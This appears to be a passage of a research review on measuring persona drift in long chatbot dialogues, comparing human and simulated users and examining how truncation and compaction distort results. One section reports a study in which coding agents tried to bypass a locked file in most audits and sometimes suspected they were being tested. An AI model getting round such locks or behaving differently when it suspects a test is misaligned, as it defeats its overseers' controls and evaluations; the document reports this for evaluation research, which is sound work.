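Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with 451 people. Three people and all 31 simulators were given each of the 165 tasks, and GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

The simulators were easier customers. In one task, the agent asked for a name and postcode, and the person replied "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave both in a full sentence and added that it unfortunately couldn't remember the order number. The simulated conversation was over in three turns and the real one took eight. GPT-4o's messages differed from people's in other ways as well:

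| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain "please", "thanks", "sorry" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers also prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal facts gradually, vary its tone and push back. On 50 tasks, its messages became less polite, as intended, but it now expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

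The four simulators specially trained to imitate users or people gave success rates below the human figure. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complicated instructions. A low success rate therefore does not prove that a simulator is realistic.

Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent's success rate with simulated customers can be lower or higher than its rate with people. They ran τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then selected three tasks for each possible number of successes, from none to five. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of participants in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

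Some of the first error probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task that the agent would solve 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some "impossible" tasks failed by chance and would have gone better in a new simulation too. This explains the second error less well, because 60% is already close to the average of 50%, though each level contains only three tasks. When the researchers told the simulator to be less polite and ran it again, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level. They take this as a sign of sensitivity to the prompt, but chance alone could produce these changes. A task with a true success rate of 50% will give different totals in two sets of five runs about three quarters of the time.

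To summarise the errors, they used a calibration error,

$$E = \sum_i w_i\,\lvert h_i - s_i\rvert,$$

where $h_i$ and $s_i$ are the agent's success rates with people and with the simulator at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human conversations. The absolute values stop errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. Among white Americans who said they mostly spoke Standard American English, the agent's average success rate was 50.6%, almost exactly the simulator's 50.0%, yet the calibration error was 11.7 points.

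For Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English, the success rate was 39.4% and the calibration error was 20.3 points. The difference in success remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They recruited only these two combinations of race and dialect, so the study can't show that dialect itself was the cause. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap in success was larger, at 19 points, but one of those groups had only 22 members. Differences between participants in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were small enough to be due to chance.

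In samples of 45 failed conversations each, the researchers blamed the user alone for 62.2% of failures with people and 40.0% with the simulator. Role-playing may explain some of the difference, because a participant can misread a paragraph about which skateboard to exchange, while a real customer knows which one they want. The human success rate is therefore also an imperfect measure of success in real use.

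Dou and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about simulators. Their 107 participants had 909 conversations with nine assistants and rated each one. GPT-4o then played the user, and a judge model rated the same assistants. With a basic prompt that asked the simulator to think before writing, the two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. Adding profiles of individual participants to the prompt raised these figures to 0.77 and 0.70. The best profile for mathematics described how the person interacted, including message length and how often they asked for clarification. A full profile with background and preferences worked best for documents.

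These correlations may be too high because the profiles came from the same conversations that people had rated. A profile may record frequent requests for clarification as the student's habit even though a poor tutor caused them, as in the labelling problem from *Controllable User Simulation*. Taking each profile from a conversation with a different assistant would avoid this.

### Why the three results are compatible

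Zhou et al. and Seshadri et al. each tested one agent with people and asked whether simulators gave the right success rate. Dou et al. tested nine assistants and asked whether simulators ranked them correctly. A simulator can rank assistants correctly even when all its scores are wrong. For example, if three assistants score 50, 60 and 70 with people and 64, 73 and 81 with a simulator, the simulator's scores are 11 to 14 points too high, but the ranking is the same.

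The nine assistants were also fairly easy to put in order, since they ranged from small open models to GPT-4o. In the document task, people rated all but two weak assistants about equally. A simulator that can identify a weak assistant may still be unable to distinguish between two good ones.

The correlations also compare averages over groups of conversations, which hides individual differences. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point out of ten in 41.9% of cases, so a single simulated rating cannot match both.

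The same simulator can also make some tasks easier and others harder than a person would. It may always supply the missing order number, but stick to its instructions where a person would accept a compromise. The average error then depends on the mix of tasks. The two customer-service studies also used different agents and different sets of tasks, so their human success rates of 63.6% and 45.2% aren't directly comparable.

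None of the three papers tested whether a simulator's bias stays constant as a conversation gets longer, which matters for a drift study. A simulator that is too friendly by the same amount in every round may shift the whole drift curve without changing its slope, but one that becomes friendlier as the conversation continues can create a slope. The conversations tested were short and about tasks, and agreement on which assistant is the best tutor after eight rounds is weak evidence about round 50.

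### Longer contact with the same model

The trial by Fang and colleagues lasted longer, but its conversations were short. Each participant used GPT-4o through ChatGPT by text, in a neutral voice or in a more expressive one. They discussed personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. The researchers told them to start a conversation each day. The trial produced more than 300,000 messages in a month, or roughly 11 per person per day, so hardly any of the conversations were long.

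The main results concern the participants' loneliness, contact with other people and dependence on the chatbot, but the researchers also used language models to classify the chatbot's replies. They classified 47.4% of its text replies as empathetic, compared with 28.5% of those in the neutral voice. The chatbot ignored the user's boundaries in 3.2% of text replies and 14.2% of replies in the expressive voice. These figures describe its character, but they are averages over the whole month for each version, so they don't show whether it became more or less empathetic in week four. Scoring the same replies by week would be a useful first step. To test for drift, researchers would also need to ask the chatbot a fixed set of probe questions.

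*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) covers the same 981 people and also reports how their well-being changed. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked to a chatbot on seven days and rated their loneliness before and after each session. Loneliness also fell over the week in the comparison group. Repeated measurement can produce a trend by itself, so a drift study that gives a model the same probe every day also needs a comparison if the model can access its earlier answers.

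Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring a persona. They looked for 14 human-like behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings or a childhood, in simulated conversations of five rounds. For nine of the 14, at least half of the first appearances came after round 1. Testing with a single question therefore isn't enough, but this result doesn't show that the model was changing. Even if a behaviour had a constant 10% chance of appearing in each round, about 76% of its first appearances in five rounds would come after round 1.

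They then had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show these behaviours often and the other rarely. People rated the first version as more human-like, at 4.0 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for the second. This confirms that the behaviours affect how people see a model. The experiment didn't test whether people draw out the same behaviours as the simulated user does, or at the same point in the conversation.

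None of these studies measures persona drift directly. In the debates between GPT-4o and 266 people, described earlier, the model's stated opinion did change, but it was measured only before and after a single debate.

### The labour in 100 long dialogues

Suppose researchers want 100 dialogues of 50 rounds, and a participant needs 90 seconds per round to read the reply and write the next message. That comes to

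$$100 \times 50 \times 90\ \text{s} = 450{,}000\ \text{s} = 125\ \text{hours}.$$

Each participant would talk for 75 minutes. At \$20 an hour, the wages would be \$2,500, before platform fees and the researchers' own time.

The 90-second figure is a rough guess. Seshadri and colleagues expected four conversations of about 15 turns each to take 35 to 40 minutes, or about 75 seconds per round if every message counts as a turn. The mathematics conversations that Dou and colleagues collected took more than two and a half minutes per round. At that pace, the 100 dialogues would take over 210 hours and cost more than \$4,200. Long answers about difficult subjects take time to read, and a drift study may need conversations of this kind.

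Dropouts add to the cost. If one participant in five leaves halfway through, researchers need 125 people to get 100 complete dialogues, and the 25 partial ones add almost 16 hours. This tests only one model under one set of instructions. Comparing ten models would take 1,250 hours even without dropouts. With a simulator, researchers pay for computing but not wages.

### Checking a large simulation with a few people

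Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard tasks. Researchers should report whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions hold with human participants. They should also use one set of human conversations to improve the simulator and another to test it.

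For a drift study, the small sample can also correct the large one. Let $\bar{s}$ be the average fall in the persona score over $N$ simulated dialogues. Researchers then collect $n$ matched pairs, in which a person and a simulator receive the same task. If $h_i$ and $s_i$ are the falls in pair $i$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{D} = \bar{s} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - s_i).$$

If both kinds of dialogue vary equally, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the falls within a pair have correlation $\rho$, the variance of this estimate is

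$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N} + \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

With people alone, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$, so the simulations help only if $\rho$ is above about one half. For example, with $\sigma = 0.2$ and 25 pairs, people alone would give a standard error of 0.040. With 1,000 simulated dialogues added, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.032 if $\rho$ is 0.7, but 0.048 if it is 0.3. Giving the simulated part less weight would avoid this loss of precision, but a poor simulator would still add little. Two people often rate the same assistant differently, so a high correlation between individual dialogues is far from certain.

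Twenty-five human dialogues of 50 rounds would take about 31 hours at the pace assumed above. That sample is large enough to show that a score falling by 0.30 with simulated partners falls by only 0.10 with people, but too small to determine which of two models is steadier if their scores fall by 0.10 and 0.13.

If researchers spent the same 31 hours on more than 150 dialogues of eight rounds, they would measure round 8 more precisely but learn nothing about round 50, where a simulator is more likely to have left its role. Some of the human dialogues therefore have to be as long as the simulated ones. Researchers should also put the probes on forks of the dialogue, as in the LLaMA2 experiment, so that participants never see them.

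## How closely test dialogues resemble real use

A dialogue with a paid participant has a real person in it, but it can still differ from ordinary use, because the researchers chose the task and decided how long the conversation would last. Ecological validity, or how far a test result holds in real use, depends on at least seven features of a dialogue, and a test can be realistic in six of them and fail in the seventh. Here is how that could happen to a museum that tries out its chatbot on simulated visitors:

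| Feature | How the test can fail on this feature alone |
|---|---|
| Session length | Real visitors leave after three questions, but the test runs for 50 rounds |
| Topic mix | Half the test is about the meaning of art, while most visitors ask about tickets |
| User style | Simulated visitors write polite paragraphs, and real ones type "toilets?" |
| Emotional course | The simulated visitor stays cheerful, while a real one gets tired and cross |
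| Pauses and returns | The test runs without a break, but a real visitor stops for lunch and comes back |
| System prompt and tools | The researchers leave out the museum's instructions or its map |
| Appearance of a test | The chatbot suspects that the visitor is artificial and behaves more carefully |

### How long real conversations last

Most conversations with chatbots are short. The ChatGPT users in *WildChat* (2024) averaged 2.52 rounds per conversation, and only 3.7% of conversations had more than ten rounds. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains a million conversations that 210,000 people had with 25 models, and *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports that these averaged two rounds.

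More recent figures vary considerably between products. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) compares four products in the ShareChat collection, and *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) covers one company's customer-service chats. In *PersonaForge*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,000 sessions with agents that use software tools, half of them from an assistant deployed in their own organisation.

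| Kind of conversation | Mean rounds | Median rounds |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, in WildChat | 3.3 | 2 |
| ChatGPT, in ShareChat | 7.5 | 3 |
| Gemini, in ShareChat | 11.2 | 3 |
| Grok, in ShareChat | 6.2 | 3 |
| Perplexity, in ShareChat | 1.6 | 1 |
| Customer service | not given | 3 |
| Agents with tools, sessions of two or more rounds | 25.8 | 10 |

The WildChat mean differs from the 2.52 above, presumably because it comes from a different selection of conversations. A few very long sessions raise the means well above the medians.

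By these figures, even the eight-round chats that Li and colleagues used with LLaMA2 are unusually long. The 15-round conversations in the Assistant Axis experiment and the 20-turn debates between models would be among the longest few per cent in WildChat. For an agent that edits code or files, 20 rounds is ordinary and 100 wouldn't be very unusual, given that the sessions donated to *ContextEcho* had at least 28 user turns each.

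A long chat log may contain several separate conversations. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) found that over 65% of the ChatGPT conversations in one collection ended within ten messages, while some had more than 700. It suggests that the users with the longest logs never opened a new chat when they finished with a topic. If so, a test dialogue that stays on one subject for 350 rounds would match those logs in length but not in their changes of topic.

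### Why rare long conversations still matter

Only 3.7% of the WildChat conversations went beyond ten rounds, but each of those has at least 11. Together they contain at least

$$\frac{0.037 \times 11}{2.52} \approx 16\%$$

of all the rounds in the collection.

If drift makes a model worse over time, the harm will be concentrated there too. Let $S(t)$ be the share of conversations that reach round $t$, and $r(t)$ the chance of a harmful reply in that round. The expected number of harmful replies per conversation is

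$$\sum_t S(t)\,r(t),$$

so a high $r(t)$ can make up for a low $S(t)$. In a million conversations like those in WildChat, 37,000 go beyond ten rounds. If one in a hundred of these went wrong, there would be 370 cases. The other 963,000 conversations would produce as many only if one in 2,600 went wrong.

People who stay in a conversation for 50 rounds differ from the average user. They may be lonely, absorbed in a story, or halfway through a difficult project. A simulated user for a 50-round test should resemble them, because researchers can't estimate $r(50)$ by keeping an average user in the conversation that long.

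### Topics and interruptions

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted conversations by topic. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of them, while programming and self-expression each had a relatively small share. The Assistant Axis experiment gave equal space to coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophy, and its models drifted most in therapy-like talks and philosophy. If a persona score fell by 0.4 in those two subjects and not at all in the others, the average fall in the experiment would be 0.2. If the two subjects made up 3% of real use, the average fall in real use would be 0.012.

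Reporting each subject separately, as Lu and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem because readers can apply their own weights. A subject with a small weight can still affect many people. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, cite OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million people a week who express suicidal intent or plans to ChatGPT. A subject's share of all conversations may also differ from its share of long ones, because a recipe question takes two rounds and a conversation about grief may take fifty.

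Real conversations also include breaks, whereas simulated dialogues normally run straight through. *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025) found that the vast majority of pauses between messages were short, though some lasted several days. The model may have no information about how much time has passed unless the app supplies the date, but someone who was desperate on Monday may return on Thursday to ask about trains. In *ContextEcho*, a brief exchange about converting units partly undid the change in a model's answers, so returning with an unrelated question might have a similar effect. If so, a test without pauses would overstate the drift.

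### Real and simulated users with the same tasks

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed comparison of style. They selected about 1,000 English conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which a person worked on one task for at least four rounds. The tasks covered 16 areas, such as nutrition, job applications and song lyrics. A model summarised each task in a sentence or so, and seven simulated users then tried to complete it with GPT-4o mini, which had no system prompt.

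Liu and colleagues compared the two sets of dialogues on eight dimensions: length, language errors, vocabulary and readability, the purpose of each message, feedback to the chatbot, emotions, personal details and apparent knowledge. For dimensions with categories, they used the *total variation distance*,

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \lvert p_k - q_k\rvert,$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of category $k$ among real and simulated users. If 80% of real messages contain no feedback and 20% contain some, and the simulated user has these shares reversed, the distance is 0.6. The table gives distances multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

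| User | Rounds | Words per dialogue | Distance in feedback | Distance in personal details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 7.01 | 150 | | |
| UserLM-8b | 7.43 | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, "a human user" | 7.01 | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, persona to fit the task | 6.34 | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, "a human user" | 5.03 | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, persona to fit the task | 7.01 | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

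The prompted models wrote far more than people did, praised the chatbot more and often expressed joy. A persona written for the task made them less realistic in one respect, because they kept mentioning their relatives, past activities and plans. UserLM-8b, the simulator that Naous and colleagues trained on WildChat, came closest to people overall, but it had an advantage because some of the test conversations also came from WildChat. It still did not reproduce people's tendency to express more sadness when writing songs and poems than when choosing a brand name.

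Liu and colleagues infer that tests with simulated users may make chatbots look better than they are. The customer-service results from Zhou and colleagues support this for most prompted simulators, but the dialogues compared here don't establish it, because the real and simulated users talked to different assistants. The most common assistant in LMSYS-Chat-1M was Vicuna, an early open model. People who got poor answers from Vicuna had less reason to praise it than simulated users had to praise GPT-4o mini. Having people repeat some of the tasks with GPT-4o mini would show how much of the difference in feedback comes from the users.

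The similar numbers of rounds are also weaker evidence of realism than they seem, because the program didn't let simulated users leave before round 4 and ended any dialogue that reached round 10. *Screen Before You Serve* capped its simulated customers at eight messages each, and a quarter of them reached the cap. Its typical simulated chat was twice as long as a real one (six user messages against three), but none reached ten messages, while about one in twenty real chats did.

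The order of a user's moods matters as much to the study of drift as how often each mood occurs. Someone who goes from calm to despair expresses the same emotions as someone who goes from despair to calm, so comparing overall frequencies can't distinguish them. A simulator could therefore match real users on the emotion measure and still produce quite different conversations with the tested model.

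### Asking a judge who is human

Judges can detect things that a list of dimensions leaves out. In *MIRRORBENCH*, Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) had six models re-enact the users in 795 conversations. The average length was between 2.0 and 7.0 turns, depending on the source. The assistant's replies followed the course of the original conversation, so a strange message from a simulated user couldn't derail the dialogue as it might in a live test. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the most convincing simulated users were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 itself.

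In two of the four sources, the judge chose these simulated users over real people as the more human ones more than half the time. A judge that could not tell them apart would choose each equally often, so the simulated users still differed from real people in ways that led the judge to the wrong answer. With GPT-4o as the user, a score for similarity to the real person also varied with the judging model, from about 0.45 to 0.81.

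A simulated user can sound more human when it is given less information about the person it imitates. On one source, Claude Sonnet 4 normally received a short description of the person's aims and manner. When it received only a topic of a few words, its score for sounding human rose from 0.620 to 0.838, while its similarity to the actual person fell slightly, from 0.213 to 0.189. In one source, the two models that the judge found most human still used less varied words than people did, as did the other four models.

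Lv and colleagues report a more favourable result with human annotators. The simulated users in *PersonaForge* have a personality, some flaws and a set of memories that they can reveal as the conversation goes on. Annotators read 16 real transcripts, 16 from this simulator and 32 from two other versions of it, without knowing which was which. They judged 75% of the real users and 72% of the simulated ones to be human. They correctly told real from simulated users 51.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

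The percentages are consistent with two judgements per transcript. If so, the result is 24 out of 32 against 23 out of 32, a difference of one judgement, and the 51.6% is 33 correct answers out of 64. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 63%. If annotators could spot the simulated user 60% of the time, a test of this size would fail to show it about seven times out of ten.

Annotators agreed no more often than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of −0.04 (1 is perfect agreement). Lv and colleagues take this to mean that nothing in the transcripts revealed whether a user was simulated, but annotators who were bad at the task would produce the same figure. The annotators also judged 66% and 62% of the users from the other two versions of the simulator to be human, only two or three judgements fewer than for the full version. One of those versions lacked parts of the prompt that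 were meant to make it realistic. Adding some obviously artificial users would show whether the annotators could recognise simulated users at all.

The transcripts averaged only about six user messages. Among the real agent sessions that Lv and colleagues analysed, those with more than one round had a median of ten user messages and a mean of 25.8. If each simulated message had a 2% chance of containing an obvious giveaway, 11% of six-message dialogues would contain at least one, compared with 70% of 60-message dialogues. The test therefore offers little evidence about whether the simulator would pass a longer one.

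### Continuing a real session

Researchers can make a test dialogue more realistic by starting from a real one. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested whether coding agents overstep their instructions, for example by using a colleague's login. They cut 100 coding sessions partway through and had DeepSeek V4 Flash continue as the user and make up the output of the agent's tools. They ran three agents through three scenarios on each session, for a total of 900 audits with at most three new exchanges each.

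A judge compared each transcript with 30 real ones and picked the more realistic of each pair. Ten of the original sessions won 43% of these comparisons, and the 90 audits that continued them won 42%. Audits with a scenario invented from the start won 29%, so the judge could recognise some artificial dialogues.

However, the transcripts included the real beginning. The 100 sessions had a median of eight turns, so in many cases most of the conversation was probably genuine. That would help explain why 92% of the variation in the audits' win rates came from differences between the original sessions. A harder test would show the judge only the new messages, next to the ones the real person wrote at that point.

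These audits also address the last feature in the museum table. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, which would hide drift, or may treat the conversation as fiction and play along. Lim and Neo searched all 900 transcripts for such suspicions. No agent stated outright that it was in a test, but the search marked five cases as unsure, including one in which Kimi K3 wondered whether a locked file was a "test/sandbox mechanism". In the 100 real sessions, the search found one case.

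This comparison is rough, because one case in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. An agent can also suspect a test without writing it down. All the sessions came from Claude Code, but none of the three agents was a Claude model, so an agent might have noticed that the earlier replies weren't its own. The search didn't look for signs of that. Three exchanges give an agent much less chance to become suspicious than 50 rounds with a user who never tires or wanders off.

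Even a dialogue that looks real can mislead about how often something happens. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file that was locked, and agents tried to get round the lock in 87 to 94% of audits. Those rates apply only when a file is locked, and most files aren't. The rates also fell sharply when a project file prohibited editing read-only files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing it altogether, and Kimi K3 did it in 13 of 100 audits. A test with realistic users but the wrong instructions could therefore be wrong by 80 or 90 percentage points.

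### Realistic compared with what?

All these measures compare test dialogues with something real, but Belli and colleagues doubt that the right standard for comparison is clear. Their test, *VERA-MH*, checks how chatbots respond to people who may be at risk of suicide, in conversations of up to 30 turns. Early versions of the simulated users wrote several paragraphs of correct English, put their state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues changed the instructions, and clinicians rated the realism of the conversations in a related study. But they warn against reading much into those ratings, because clinicians know therapy transcripts best and people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist.

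The natural standard for a 50-round drift test would be real 50-round conversations between similar people and the same model. Few raters have read such conversations, because the companies that hold them have good reasons to keep them private. Liu and colleagues write that WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M may no longer represent how people use chatbots, so a simulator that matches these logs perfectly might still be out of date.

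### Looking real and producing the same drift

None of these studies of realism measured persona drift. A simulated user might make realistic typos but never mention despair, and so never cause the drift that Lu and colleagues saw in therapy-like conversations. A stiff, wordy simulated user might still cause the same drift as a person if the tested model reacts mainly to the subject.

In one case, a blind test would be enough. Let $\delta$ now be the total variation distance between whole dialogues that model $M$ has with real users $R$ and with a simulated partner $P$. If a judge sees equal numbers of both, the best possible judge is right with probability $(1+\delta)/2$. For any persona score between 0 and 1, it is also true that

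$$\lvert D_{M,P}(t) - D_{M,R}(t)\rvert \le \delta$$

at every round the dialogues cover. So if a perfect judge were right only 51.6% of the time, the two drift curves could differ by at most 0.03. Human annotators are not perfect judges. They look for tone and spelling, and may overlook whatever it is that changes the model. And at 63%, the upper end of the plausible range for *PersonaForge*, the curves could differ by 0.26 even if the judge were perfect.

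The guarantee also weakens with length. If, given the same history, the simulated user's next message differs from a person's by at most $\varepsilon$ in every round, the curves can differ by up to $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$ after $t$ rounds. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 0.06 after six rounds and 0.45 after 60. The real difference may be much smaller than this worst case, but a blind test of short transcripts can't show that.

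Direct evidence would come from comparing how the same model, with the same system prompt and tools, behaves with real users and with simulated ones. Researchers would branch copies of each conversation at, say, rounds 5, 20 and 50, give every copy the same probes, and check whether average scores for the two groups agree within a margin chosen beforehand. The lack of a significant difference isn't enough to show agreement, since small studies often miss real differences. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, it takes about 120 dialogues of each kind to measure the difference at one round to within 0.05. At least one of the tested models should be known to drift with real users, because if every model were steady, even a simulator too bland to cause drift would produce matching scores.

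A company that runs a chatbot could do this with consenting users, because it already has long sessions and can fork them without interrupting anyone. Outside researchers could start with a simpler experiment that changes one feature at a time. For example, they could have a program make a simulated user's messages short and misspelt while keeping the content, then check whether the tested model's persona score changes. If it doesn't, that difference between real and simulated users matters little for drift. They could also change the model that plays the user. When Lv and colleagues used GPT-5.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.6 as the simulated user, the task score of Claude Opus 4.6 as the tested model fell from 88.2% to 79.7%.

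## Truncation, summaries and memory in very long dialogues

When a dialogue outgrows the context window, the program that runs the model may drop or summarise part of it, which may cause an apparent change of character.

Anthropic's *Context windows* lists windows of a million tokens for the company's newer models and 200,000 for the others, enough for several hundred rounds of ordinary chat. Cuts still happen because coding agents fill the window with tool output, many open models have smaller windows, and operators often shorten the text before they have to. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the text grows. Its *Compaction*, from May 2026, gives 150,000 tokens as the default trigger for summarising.

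The simplest way to handle a conversation that is too long is to return an error. Anthropic's API does this, and so does OpenAI's by default, according to documentation quoted in *Conversations API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI's API can also be set to drop the oldest items instead. Anthropic notes that chat apps such as claude.ai can do the same.

Coding agents usually rely on compaction. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), compaction typically starts when the conversation fills 90 to 95% of the context window, but agents differ in how they ask for the summary and what they keep word for word. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes a popular alternative, deleting the results of old tool calls. Some products also have a memory, which stores facts outside the conversation and inserts them later.

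### One dialogue at round 180

Suppose a museum's chatbot has a system prompt of 1,000 tokens that tells it to be formal. Each round adds 1,000 tokens, 100 from the visitor and 900 from the chatbot. In round 5, the visitor mentions that she can't climb stairs. In round 60, the chatbot starts joking and doesn't stop. In round 180, the visitor asks what to see next.

The table shows what the chatbot then reads. In the second and third rows, the program limits this input to 100,000 tokens. In the fourth and fifth, the program compacts the conversation whenever it reaches 90,000 tokens, and the compressed part takes up 1,000 tokens.

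| Rule | Instruction to be formal | Complete earlier rounds | Remark about stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | Present | 1–179 | Present |
| Drop the oldest rounds, keep the system prompt | Present | 82–179 | Missing |
| Drop the oldest text, including the system prompt | Missing | 81–179 | Missing |
| Summarise everything except the system prompt | Present | 178–179 | Only if the summary includes it |
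| Keep the visitor's messages, compress the replies | Present if the program sends it again | 169–179 | Present in her own words |
| Keep the last ten rounds and add stored facts | Present | 170–179 | Only if the memory stored and retrieved it |

Each rule also changes which of its own replies the chatbot can imitate. In the full text, 59 of its 179 earlier replies are formal. After the program drops the first 81 rounds, every remaining reply contains jokes. The system prompt still includes the instruction to be formal, but the chatbot no longer has a formal reply to imitate.

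With summaries, the amount of text the chatbot reads rises and falls. The program compacts the conversation in round 90 and again in round 178, so the chatbot reads 87 complete rounds in round 177 but only two in round 180. Two probes three rounds apart would therefore test it under very different conditions.

The fifth rule follows OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, which returns all the user's messages and a single item that replaces the rest. If the chatbot joked because the visitor did, the visitor's jokes remain, but the chatbot's are compressed into that item. Researchers can't check the item's contents, because OpenAI encrypts it and doesn't intend people to interpret it.

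### How a cut can pass for drift

If the program drops the system prompt along with the oldest text, the chatbot loses its instruction in round 100. It may then suddenly become less formal, as if it were losing its character, although the model would still obey the instruction if it received it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* describes safer behaviour in Inspect, the institute's software for testing models, which keeps system messages when it trims a conversation.

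An instruction can also disappear long before the window is full. OpenAI lets a program continue a conversation by giving the identifier of the previous response, but the previous instructions don't carry over. If the program sent the museum's instruction only in round 1, the model would no longer have it in round 2.

Dropping old text can also make a model look more stable than it is. Under the second rule, the chatbot reads exactly 98 earlier rounds in both round 120 and round 200. If its formality levels off around round 100, that may be because the text has stopped getting longer. Dropped rounds still influence the chatbot indirectly, since the jokes in round 82 may have been shaped by those in round 60, but the result doesn't show how the model would behave with 200 rounds in its context.

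Summarizing a dialogue can undo drift or create it. Anthropic's default summary prompt from May 2026 specifies "the state, next steps, learnings etc." The prompt for OpenAI's Codex, reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), lists progress, decisions, constraints and user preferences. Neither mentions tone or character. A summary in neutral prose would remove the chatbot's jokes from its context, and the chatbot might become formal again. But if the visitor had asked it in round 2 to talk like a pirate, a summary that omitted the request would end the pirate talk, and a judge might record that as drift. In the coding sessions that Ding and colleagues studied, compaction did not reliably reverse the change in manner, so researchers shouldn't assume that a summary will.

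The two prompts also attribute the earlier work differently. Anthropic's describes the transcript as written by the model itself, while Codex introduces the finished summary with "Another language model started to solve this problem". If models drift partly by imitating what they take to be their own earlier replies, the second wording might reduce this drift. Researchers could test this by changing only the introduction to the summary.

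Summarizing a dialogue repeatedly loses more information. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) quotes a warning in Codex that several compactions can make the model less accurate. In *RECAP* (2026), each new summary replaces the last, so a fact survives only if every summary repeats it. A fact with a 90% chance of surviving each summary has a 59% chance of surviving five. Inspect lets researchers choose a different model to write the summaries, which may introduce that model's style.

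Two models that receive the same visible dialogue may have different text in their context. Anthropic's newer models keep the private reasoning from earlier replies, while many older ones discard it. If the chatbot reasoned in round 12 that it should stay formal, a newer model could still use that reasoning in round 50, but an older one that had discarded it could not. A difference in drift between the two might then come from how they handle old reasoning.

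These cuts are easy to miss afterwards because Inspect shortens only the text sent to the model and keeps the full history for the researchers. Someone reading the log will see the visitor's remark about stairs and then, in round 180, a recommendation to climb the tower. The chatbot seems careless, even though the remark may have been missing from the text it received for that round.

As with role collapse, averaging over many dialogues blurs these jumps, because wordier dialogues reach the limit sooner. Researchers can align the curves at each compaction instead of at round 1.

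### When the partner's context is cut

A simulated visitor has a context window as well, and the program may shorten its text by a different rule. Let $g_M$ and $g_P$ be the rules that turn the full history into what the tested model and the partner read. The two draws in each round become

$$u_t \sim P(\cdot \mid c_P, g_P(H_{t-1})), \qquad v_t \sim M(\cdot \mid c_M, g_M(H_{t-1}), u_t).$$

Role collapse becomes more likely if the partner loses its own instructions. Trained simulators are also limited by the length of text they were trained on. UserLM-8b was trained on at most 2,048 tokens at a time, which would cover only about two rounds of the museum dialogue.

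Truncating the dialogue at the same point for the chatbot and the simulated visitor can hide the chatbot's memory lapses. A real visitor who has said she can't climb stairs will remember this and object if the chatbot suggests a tower. A simulated visitor that has also lost the remark may accept the suggestion. The safest arrangement is to keep fixed facts about the visitor in the simulated visitor's prompt and send that prompt in every round.

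### Persona dialogues of 102 rounds

Most of these complications disappear when the whole dialogue fits in the context window, as in *Persistent Personas?* (EACL, March 2026). The researchers tested seven models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used a system message to instruct each model to play one of eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat or HAL 9000, and never to reveal that it was an AI. They also ran every model without a character to see its default behaviour.

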